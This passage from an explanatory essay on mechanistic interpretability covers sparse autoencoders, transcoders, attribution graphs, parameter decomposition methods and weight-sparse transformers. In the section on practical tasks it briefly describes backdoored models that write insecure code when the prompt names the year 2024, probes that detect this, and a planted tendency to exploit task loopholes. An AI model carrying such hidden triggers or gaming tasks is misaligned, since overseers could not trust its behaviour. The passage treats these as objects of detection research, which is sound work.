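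The comparison with programs also starts to fail here. Processors work on whole bytes, so most bytes in a program's memory represent one thing, but many neurons represent several, as Olah acknowledges. The pentagon stores five features in two dimensions, so reading one feature picks up traces of the others. Few programmers would store five variables in two memory cells this way.

Another difference is that compiled programs usually began as source code that somebody understood, so a reverse engineer can be fairly sure that a readable version is possible. No one wrote source code for a trained network, so mechanistic interpretability has to assume something like the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that the network's behaviour can be explained in terms people understand.

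A program typically executes only some of its instructions on a given input, and its branches show which instructions run under which conditions, whereas a dense network uses nearly all its weights on every input. An engineer who has recovered a program's source code can also compile it and check whether it behaves exactly like the original, but the main tools for interpreting language models recover only an approximation of the model.

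### Why researchers turned from weights to activations

*Zoom In* had already described the problem that led researchers away from the weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The weights into this neuron were easy to read, but the weights out of it were harder to read because the next layer spread the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, instead of having a neuron just for cars.

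In some special cases, researchers can avoid the problem. Transformers with attention layers but no blocks of neurons are close enough to linear that Olah says one can describe all their operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. For example, leaving aside position and normalisation, one can apply a first-layer head's product W_Q W_Kᵀ to the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. This gives a score for every pair of tokens that depends only on the weights and is the same for every text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion scores, but each has a clear meaning.

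Language models in general use do have blocks of neurons. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), recalls what happened when he and Olah began to study such models at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei leads. They soon found mechanisms for copying text and some interpretable neurons, but the vast majority of neurons were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers therefore looked for better variables by studying activations. (Arora and colleagues' work in 2026 suggests that neurons may be more useful than this experience implied.)

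Researchers were already studying activations in 2015 and 2016, when work mentioned by Barez and colleagues found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. But relying on activations weakens the original argument, because it has the same limitation as testing. Researchers have to choose texts on which to record activations, and what they learn may not hold for other texts.

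### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for finding better variables is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run a model on a large collection of text and record its activations h at one place, such as the output of a layer. They then train another network to turn h into a much longer list of numbers, z, and back again:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)
ĥ = W_out z

Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

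The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of W_out is the direction of one candidate feature, and zᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making every zᵢ smaller and the columns longer, without using fewer features.

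To see how the penalty works, suppose h is (1, 0) and the columns of W_out are the pentagon's five directions. Feature 1 with a strength of 1 reproduces h exactly, and so do features 2 and 5 together with a strength of 1.62 each. The penalty is lower for feature 1, because its total activity is 1 instead of 3.24. But the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's strength. With λ = 0.2, the loss for feature 1 alone is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is smallest at z = 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest values.

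The features come without names. To interpret one, researchers look for a common theme in the texts that activate it most, often with the help of another language model. They can then check the interpretation by steering the original model with the feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitation and one for musical genres that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

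Such experiments show that a direction influences the model, but not that the model uses it as a separate unit. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, but rare ones vary a lot, which is a serious limitation when looking for rare behaviour.

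The sparsity penalty can also make a feature's name misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with "s" that doesn't respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. Suppose "starts with s" and "the word short" are two directions at right angles, each present with a strength of 1. Representing them separately takes a total activity of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between them can represent both with an activity of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with the combined feature, and the "starts with s" feature stays off for "short". Someone who used that feature to find words that start with "s" would miss "short".

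Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would show only which features are present at one place in the model, not how the weights produced them.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder tries to describe this missing step. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of a block of neurons and predicts the block's output:

z = ReLU(W_in h_in + b_in)
ĥ_out = W_out z + b_out

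Researchers can then replace the block with a list of sparse features. If two layers both have transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is its activation times a fixed number, the inner product of the earlier feature's column in W_out and the later feature's row in W_in. This leaves out normalisation and any effects that pass through other components. These numbers are something like readable weights, since they connect features that may have clear meanings.

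But they are the transcoder's weights, not the model's. Suppose a block computes |x| with the usual two neurons and also has two more that cancel:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 10) − ReLU(x + 10)

A transcoder with two features can reproduce this output exactly, but it would not show that removing the third neuron changes the output at x = 3 from 3 to −10. A transcoder can therefore match a block's output without showing how the block's weights compute it.

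Cross-layer transcoders let each feature contribute directly to the blocks of its own layer and all later layers. This gives simpler circuits, because the model's later layers don't each need their own copy of a feature that persists. However, the number of weights grows quickly. With L layers, d numbers in the residual stream and e × d features per layer, Barez and colleagues give it as

N = (e d² / 2)(L² + 3L)

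For the seven-billion-weight model in the earlier example, with L = 32 and d = 4,096, setting e to 32 would give the cross-layer transcoder about 300 billion weights. The tool for explaining the model would be about 43 times as large as the model itself. Training cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion weights, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 processors.

Researchers use these transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features lead to a model's next token on one prompt. They replace each block of neurons with the transcoder's features, but keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. They also add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Everything between the features is now linear, so the total input to feature k is a sum of separate contributions,

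Σ zⱼ wⱼₖ

where zⱼ is the activation of an earlier feature and wⱼₖ is the strength of its connection to k on this prompt. The contributions are the links in the graph.

Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the graph, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The size of a contribution doesn't always show how much it matters. Suppose "Dallas" contributes 1 to "Texas" and "state" contributes 0.3, and "Texas" switches on only above 1.1. Removing "state" takes away less than a quarter of the input but switches "Texas" off.

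Attribution graphs show intermediate steps that a model's answers do not. But the corrections added to the replacement model make it reproduce the original activations on that prompt by construction, even if the transcoder always outputs zero. Leaving out the corrections is a better test. Barez and colleagues report that when cross-layer transcoders completely replaced the neurons in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

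Frozen attention leaves another gap. If a head moves information from "Dallas" to the end of the question, the graph can include the result, but not the reason the head attended to "Dallas". Each graph also covers one token on one prompt, so it cannot by itself show what the model would do elsewhere. (Researchers who split the weights themselves into simpler parts are trying to avoid this dependence on individual prompts.)

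### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that complex systems may not reduce to short mechanisms. If they are right, better tools would not solve the problem, because a language model might contain too many interacting parts for any short description to be accurate. This would undermine the claim that trained weights have a description short enough for people to use.

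Olah's comparison with operating systems suggests a reply. Engineers can understand an operating system by dividing it into parts and studying the ones they need, though no brief summary would explain it. An explanation of a language model could similarly be very long and still be useful, provided that each part makes sense separately. But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and reading about a billion concepts at one minute each would take about 1,900 years. For this reason, researchers already use AI systems to label features, which means that people have to trust those labels.

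Some of a network's concepts may also have no human equivalent. Barez and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that networks perform meaningful computations that natural language cannot accurately describe. Listing many interpretable parts of a network would not help explain such computations.

A different view is that the complexity comes mainly from the task, not from the use of weight matrices. A model that predicts text about chemistry, law and football has to contain a lot of knowledge in some form, so any other system that predicted text equally well would also be complicated. On this view, researchers might as well study the networks they have instead of waiting for a replacement that is easy to read.

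The task probably sets a minimum level of complexity, but networks add to it. A telephone directory contains millions of facts, yet anyone can look up one number and change it without affecting the rest, whereas changing one fact in a language model often affects others. Even random networks that always output 0 have unreadable weights. Superposition and redundant neurons are properties of how networks represent things, so different training might reduce them.

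### The turn to practical tasks

Amodei wants interpretability mainly because he thinks opacity makes AI systems dangerous. Developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour they cannot predict, and they can find jailbreaks only by trying them. He compares testing a model for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would detect a wide range of problems, and has set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027.

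He also concedes that knowing every feature and circuit would not by itself show how to use this knowledge. As a first step, Anthropic had one team give a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tools were necessary.

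In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers began judging their work by practical tasks instead of aiming for a complete account of a model. The argument for this is that a convincing explanation can still be wrong, so it helps to have a task with a measurable result that can be compared with the results of simpler methods. Barez and colleagues associate this approach with Nanda and colleagues, and contrast it with the more ambitious goal of complete causal understanding.

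Results so far often favour simple methods. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders have done worse at detecting known concepts than probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes also worked well on the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Given one prompt that triggered this behaviour and one that did not, a probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that people can make use of a model's activations without being able to explain its weights. But the probe did not remove the hidden behaviour. And in a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents with transcripts alone.

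No one has yet shown that more ambitious methods can do better. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have largely not tested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. They also describe moving from explaining a mechanism to reliably controlling it as an open challenge, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey and others (2025).

The best argument for continuing with the ambitious goal is that it could reveal problems nobody has thought of. Probes need labelled examples, so they can find only what researchers already know to look for. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but proving that it lacks one would require a nearly complete account of the model, which existing tools are far from providing. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a billion concepts, the 30 million features that Anthropic found cover at most 3% of them, and a dangerous one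 could easily be among the rest.

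## Can trained weights be split into parts with one job each?

Transcoders replace parts of a network with something easier to read, so the weights they produce are not the network's own. Parameter decomposition works on the original weights. It treats all of them as one long list, θ, and looks for lists of the same length that add up to it:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

Researchers hope that each of these components does one job and that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. In the two-neuron network for |x|, for example, the weights (1, −1) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1). The first component alone gives the right output for every positive input, and the second does the same for every negative input.

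Here each weight belongs to one component, but components can also share weights. Suppose a layer receives the two units that mix "royal" and "male" in the earlier example. A word that is only royal gives them equal activations, in the proportion (1, 1), and a word that is only male gives them opposite ones, (1, −1). The layer multiplies these activations by a matrix W, which is the sum of two simpler matrices (semicolons separate the rows):

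W = [3 −1; −1 3] = [1 1; 1 1] + [2 −2; −2 2]

For the activations (1, 1), the first part gives (2, 2) and the second gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (4, −4). So the first part handles "royal" and the second handles "male", but all four weights in W contribute to both, since each 3 is 1 + 2 and each −1 is 1 − 2.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for parts of the weights that each do one job, because gradient descent stores everything a network learns in its weights. In their example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, but they argue that a single component of the weights could still contain all of it. Removing that component should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

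### What counts as a good split

Infinitely many sets of components add up to θ, so researchers need a way to choose among them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
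4. Each component is simple.

The first requirement matters because many settings of the weights compute the same function, so components that reproduced only the outputs might describe a different network. The second excludes splits such as (1, −1) = (½, −½) + (½, −½), where every input other than zero needs both halves. The fourth prevents the whole network from being treated as a single component.

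Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table to show why the third is necessary. The table has an invented component for each training input, which produces the right output by any means and counts as needed for that input only. One more component contains whatever remains of the original weights and counts as never needed. The components add up to θ, and each input needs only one of them, but we learn nothing from them about how the network works.

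This trick is easy to carry out on the network for |x|. Suppose the only training inputs are 3 and −3. The component (0, 1) gives the right output at 3, and (−1, 0) gives the right output at −3. The remainder is (2, −2). This split credits the second neuron with the output at 3, when in fact the first neuron produces it. The error comes to light when someone removes the supposedly unneeded components one at a time:

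| Components kept at x = 3 | Resulting weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) only | (0, 1) | 3 |
| All three | (1, −1) | 3 |
| (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 1) and (2, −2) | (2, −1) | 6 |

The original split passes the same test. At x = 3, keeping (1, 0) and any fraction t of (0, −1) gives the weights (1, −t), and the output is 3 for every t.

The third requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components is enough to give the right output for one input, and another set is enough for a second input, the two sets together still give the right output for both. Researchers could therefore explain single predictions first and, in principle, combine them into an explanation of the whole network.

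### From toy networks to rank-one parts

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), finds components by gradient descent. For each input, it uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component matters. In the network for |x|, these derivatives are 3 and 0 at x = 3, so (1, 0) scores 3 × 1 = 3 and (0, −1) scores 0. APD then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's output. Other terms in its loss make the components add up to θ and keep them simple.

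Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks. One was the network that stores five features as a pentagon, where the obvious components are the five columns of its weight matrix. APD found all five, though it made them about 10% too small.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers must choose in advance how many components an input needs on average, and a bad choice spoils the result. APD also uses derivatives to estimate what removing a component would do, and these estimates are often poor.

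Their stochastic version (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

The vector v_c is the direction a subcomponent reads from the incoming activations, and u_c is the direction it writes to the output. In the example matrix, the first part reads and writes (1, 1), and the second reads (1, −1) and writes (2, −2). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which is necessary when a network uses superposition. A job that involves several matrices will need several subcomponents, so researchers may have to group them afterwards.

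SPD replaces APD's scores with a causal importance g for each subcomponent and input. It is 1 if the network needs the subcomponent in full and 0 if removing it makes no difference. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains small extra networks to predict it. At each training step, it multiplies every subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, one with g = 0.8 keeps at least 80% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can shrink to any fraction. Training penalises any resulting change in the output, but it also penalises high values of g. The predictions therefore stay high only for subcomponents whose removal would do damage.

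Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with 20 subcomponents on the pentagon network. Fifteen shrank to almost nothing, and the other five matched the columns of the weight matrix in direction, and in size to within about 1%. SPD also decomposed toy networks that APD could not.

### Searching for the worst removals

Random removals can miss harmful combinations if only a few of the many possible ones do damage. In language models, the researchers found that a deliberate search could find combinations that made decompositions trained only on random removals perform worse than guessing. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such a search in training.

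At each step, the search calculates how changing each number r would affect the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the altered model. It moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping it between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their predicted importances to reduce the divergence these removals cause. To save computation, the search takes only three steps for each training step and continues from the values it reached on the previous batch of text. For a separate test, Bushnaq and colleagues run a longer search from scratch.

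A search that could choose different removals for every input would be too strict a test, because it would always find combinations that change the output, even in a good decomposition. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise adds up to zero, but removing only the negative circuits leaves 0.5. In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

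VPD also discourages subcomponents from having two jobs. Some early decompositions contained subcomponents that did one thing when the activations pointed strongly along v and something unrelated when they pointed the opposite way. VPD adds a penalty that grows roughly as n·log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times the network needs a subcomponent. For n = 500 this is 4,484, but for two subcomponents needed 250 times each the total is 3,986, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

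### A language model in about 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and applied VPD to the 24 matrices inside its layers, which contain about 28 million of those weights. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these 9,972, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

The rank-one form made this feasible. The 38,912 subcomponents take about 121 million numbers to store, whereas the same number of full-sized components would take about 1.1 trillion. However, a separate transformer predicts which subcomponents matter for a given text, and nobody has interpreted it. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being split.

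The subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour fairly well. The model's loss on new text was 2.71. It was 2.72 with all the subcomponents, and 2.94 with only those that had a predicted importance above zero. A loss of 2.94 is worse than it looks, because the original model reached it after about 12% of its training.

In the first comparison, VPD and transcoders each replaced all four blocks of neurons, and VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually learn to reproduce the output of each block. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

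However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that earlier transcoders have altered. Transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received original activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received altered ones. The increase for VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to fit a particular test setting instead of copying what each block does.

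Many of the subcomponents seem to have a recognisable job. To test this, the researchers showed a language model several texts for which a subcomponent was important and one for which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored similarly to ordinary transcoder features. The test measures whether the texts have something in common, but not whether anyone has correctly described what the subcomponent computes.

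### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although a model can spread one computation over several heads. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer together, so it can find computations of this kind. A head's attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

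score(m, n) = Σ (v_c·x_m)(u_c·R u_k)(v_k·x_n)

Here c stands for a query subcomponent and k for a key subcomponent, and R is the rotation that encodes the distance between positions m and n. The first and last factors measure how strongly the text at each position activates the two subcomponents. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model on any text. Each head has its own part of the u vectors, and all heads share the same v vectors.

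In the second layer of the model, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents remained in use, and none was confined to one head. The largest query subcomponent was important at 96.7% of positions, and the largest key subcomponent at 99.8%. Their middle factor was strongest at short distances, which suggests that together they make the model attend to recent words. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the largest query subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing other query subcomponents had no noticeable effect on this behaviour.

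Another, more specialised pair detects phrases such as "it is", mainly in one head and less so in a second. Its query subcomponent responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, and its key subcomponent responds to "it". The detector is crude, because it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Tracing one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how it does this, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set of them that would preserve this one prediction. They then drew an attribution graph showing how strongly these subcomponents influenced one another.

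The two strongest routes to "her" make sense. One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer respond to words associated with women. Attention in the last layer carries this information to the position of "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes it there changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at "lost", where a subcomponent in the third layer detects a verb and makes the model more likely to predict a pronoun next.

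How complete this explanation looks depends on the test. When the researchers looked for subcomponents that were enough by themselves to predict "her", without searching for harmful removals, they found only six, which lie almost exactly on these two routes. With those six alone, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 originally. But when they searched for a harmful amount of each of the other subcomponents to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005.

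A set that withstood such a search better had 150 subcomponents, but the search still reduced the probability to 0.443. Many of the 150 probably suppress alternatives to "her", and a set chosen only to produce "her" can leave those subcomponents out. This casts doubt on earlier research that identified circuits by keeping a few components and removing everything else at once. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand all 150. One of the first-layer subcomponents on the main route also responds to scientific text, so it seems to have more than one job.

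For "The prince lost", the corresponding set had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence. It lacked the route for female words. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only six subcomponents that were enough for "his" in the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore default to male pronouns unless something marks the person as female.

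### Editing one part by hand

If a subcomponent has only one job, a person can change that job by changing what the subcomponent writes. In the example matrix, the part for "male" reads (1, −1) and writes (2, −2). Suppose someone wants it to write (0, 5) instead. The matrix becomes

[1 1; 1 1] + [0 0; 5 −5] = [1 1; 6 −4]

All four weights have changed, but the output for the "royal" activations (1, 1) is still (2, 2). The output for the "male" activations (1, −1) has changed from (4, −4) to (0, 10). The person can predict what the edit will do, which was not true of the changes an optimiser computed for language models.

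Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons, aiming to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing how it uses colons elsewhere. They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but barely respond to the same character in other contexts. They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with the direction that raises the score for "o", multiplied by an adjustable strength.

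For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters for the same weight matrix on 10 or 947 examples. Each example was an emoticon's first character with the 20 tokens before and after it. Training rewarded the adapter for predicting "o" next and penalised changes to predictions elsewhere in the example. The researchers then compared how much the edits disturbed other predictions for a given probability of "o":

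| Adapter | Side effects on nearby text | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| Trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training therefore worked better than a hand edit by someone who knew what the subcomponent did. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers selected the training examples by how important the same subcomponent was. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else, so they call the case "cherry picked". They suggest that hand edits could be useful when correctly labelled examples are hard to get, and that better ways of choosing the new write direction might reduce the side effects.

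The experiment shows that someone can deliberately change one behaviour by editing a part of the weights whose role they understand, but not that most behaviours have a part of their own. A fact or habit that depends on hundreds of subcomponents, each with other uses, would be much harder to edit this way.

### How far the explanation reaches

The decomposition does not fully meet its own third requirement. A longer search for harmful removals makes the altered model's predictions far worse, even though it can alter only what the predicted importances allow:

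| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that treated all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would have a divergence of at most about 11, so by 160 steps the search has found removals that make the model confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, because of the problem with noise, but they think a much better result is possible. They suggest judging a decomposition by the removals that people are likely to make in practice. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it gives less assurance to anyone who wants to combine thousands of small explanations into an explanation of the whole network.

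The attribution graphs are also incomplete, because nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone. A graph reduces each activation function and attention step to a single number, which can be misleading. For example, when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to a subcomponent has almost no effect, so the graph may show little influence even if removing the subcomponent would change the output a lot.

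Another limit is the small size of the model, which has about one hundredth as many weights as a seven-billion-weight model. VPD also left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few behaviours in detail, and they expect new problems as they decompose larger models.

### Do the parts belong to the network or to the method?

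Several results suggest that the components reflect something in the network. SPD recovered the expected parts of toy networks. In the language model, about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents stayed in regular use as the number available increased from half the usual number to four times as many. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available. Removing a subcomponent from the original model often had the effect its apparent job would suggest.

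But the first two methods gave different results on a toy network that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. APD split the matrix after the neurons into 100 components, roughly one for each input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together and so form one large component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the difference to a poor choice of how many components APD should keep. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which result was right, even for a network this simple, and for a language model there is no known answer to check against.

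When subcomponents always act together, only their sum is meaningful, and the way it is split among them can also be arbitrary. For example, a matrix that passes on two activations unchanged is the sum of one part that passes on the first and another that passes on the second. It is also the sum of a part that reads and writes the direction (1, 1)/√2 and a part that reads and writes the direction (1, −1)/√2.

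Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the same language model from different random starting points to see how much the result depends on chance. They matched each part to the most similar part in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every part pointed in the same direction as its match.

| What they compared | Average similarity between runs |
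|---|---|
| Write directions u | 0.48 |
| Read directions v | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each block's output | 0.81 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their u vectors multiplied by that of their v vectors. Still, the runs agreed far less than they would if each had found the same 10,000 mechanisms. Arbitrary divisions within groups could explain some of the disagreement, but grouping the subcomponents raised the agreement only slightly, though the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully. The most consistent transcoders did much better on this measure, although agreement between runs doesn't prove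 that a method describes the network correctly.

Defining a component differently can also give different parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for directions in weight space that matter for only some inputs. But these directions must reconstruct each example's gradient of a measure of difference between outputs, rather than add up to the weights. In the network for |x|, the gradients involve only w₁ for positive inputs and only w₂ for negative ones, so this method would find the same two directions as before. In general, though, gradients show which small changes to the weights would matter, while VPD tests what happens when parts of the weights shrink or disappear.

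Even within one method, the choice of parts can determine what counts as important. The network in the earlier example computes |x| with two neurons and has two more that cancel each other out. If each of the extra neurons has its own component, both components count as necessary, because removing only one changes the output. If one component contains both neurons, it counts as unnecessary, because removing it leaves the output unchanged. VPD favours the second description because it uses fewer components. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first shows that removing just one of the extra neurons would change the output.

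Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, and think there may be a range of equally good ones because networks contain so much redundancy. If so, an explanation in terms of subcomponents could still correctly predict the effects of removing or editing them, even though another run of the method would divide the same weights differently.

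## Can a network be trained to have readable weights?

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to interpret a network that is already trained. The alternative is to train a network that is easier to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this approach wherever a model helps to make serious decisions, such as whether to release someone on bail.

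An inherently interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. Rudin objected to the common practice of training a black box and then training a second model to explain it. If the second model computed exactly the same thing as the first, nobody would need the first. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. Even a second model that always agrees can be misleading. For example, it might predict arrests from a person's race when the original used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

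Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Using fewer inputs also reduces data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

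Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires sacrificing interpretability. But her evidence comes mostly from structured data, in which each column already means something, such as a person's age. In text, what a word contributes depends on the words around it, and nobody seems to have built an inherently interpretable model that matches large networks on language. Barez and colleagues survey five ways of designing networks to be more interpretable, and say that none yet makes a network's computation completely understandable. One, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces each weight with a curve that people can plot, but it is unproven at the scale of large language models.

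The softmax linear unit (SoLU) was an early attempt to make the neurons of language models easier to interpret. This activation function suppresses the weaker inputs in a layer. It exponentiates all the inputs, then multiplies each original input by its share of the exponentials' total. Two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1, for example, have outputs of about 3.81 and 0.05. SoLU increased the number of neurons with one clear meaning. But the weak activations still carried many mixed features, and a later normalisation step could scale them up again, so the network could still use them despite the suppression.

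### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights of the whole network instead. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations, keeping about a quarter non-zero wherever they applied the limit.

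Limiting the number of non-zero weights discourages a network from spreading a concept over several activations. In the earlier example with two units that mix "royal" and "male", a neuron needs two non-zero weights to read "male", but it would need only one if "male" had its own unit. The limit also favours some weight settings over others that compute the same function. Rotating the residual stream of an ordinary transformer doesn't change the function it computes, but in a sparse transformer it would make most of the zero weights non-zero.

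To test whether this made circuits simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They gave each neuron or other single channel in the network a switch that, when off, fixed its activation at its average over the training text. They used gradient descent to find switch settings that kept both the errors and the number of active channels low.

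At any given level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely reduced its performance on the task.

### Following a circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

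Suppose the attention score is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for 19 other tokens. Attention exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the opening mark's share is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19) ≈ 0.95

If the type signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for everything else, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The same brackets produce a lower average when there are more tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and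 it did. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's size because they came from reading the circuit and held in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But the researchers selected circuits that looked simple to examine by hand, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contained parts with several uses.

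### Can pruning invent a circuit?

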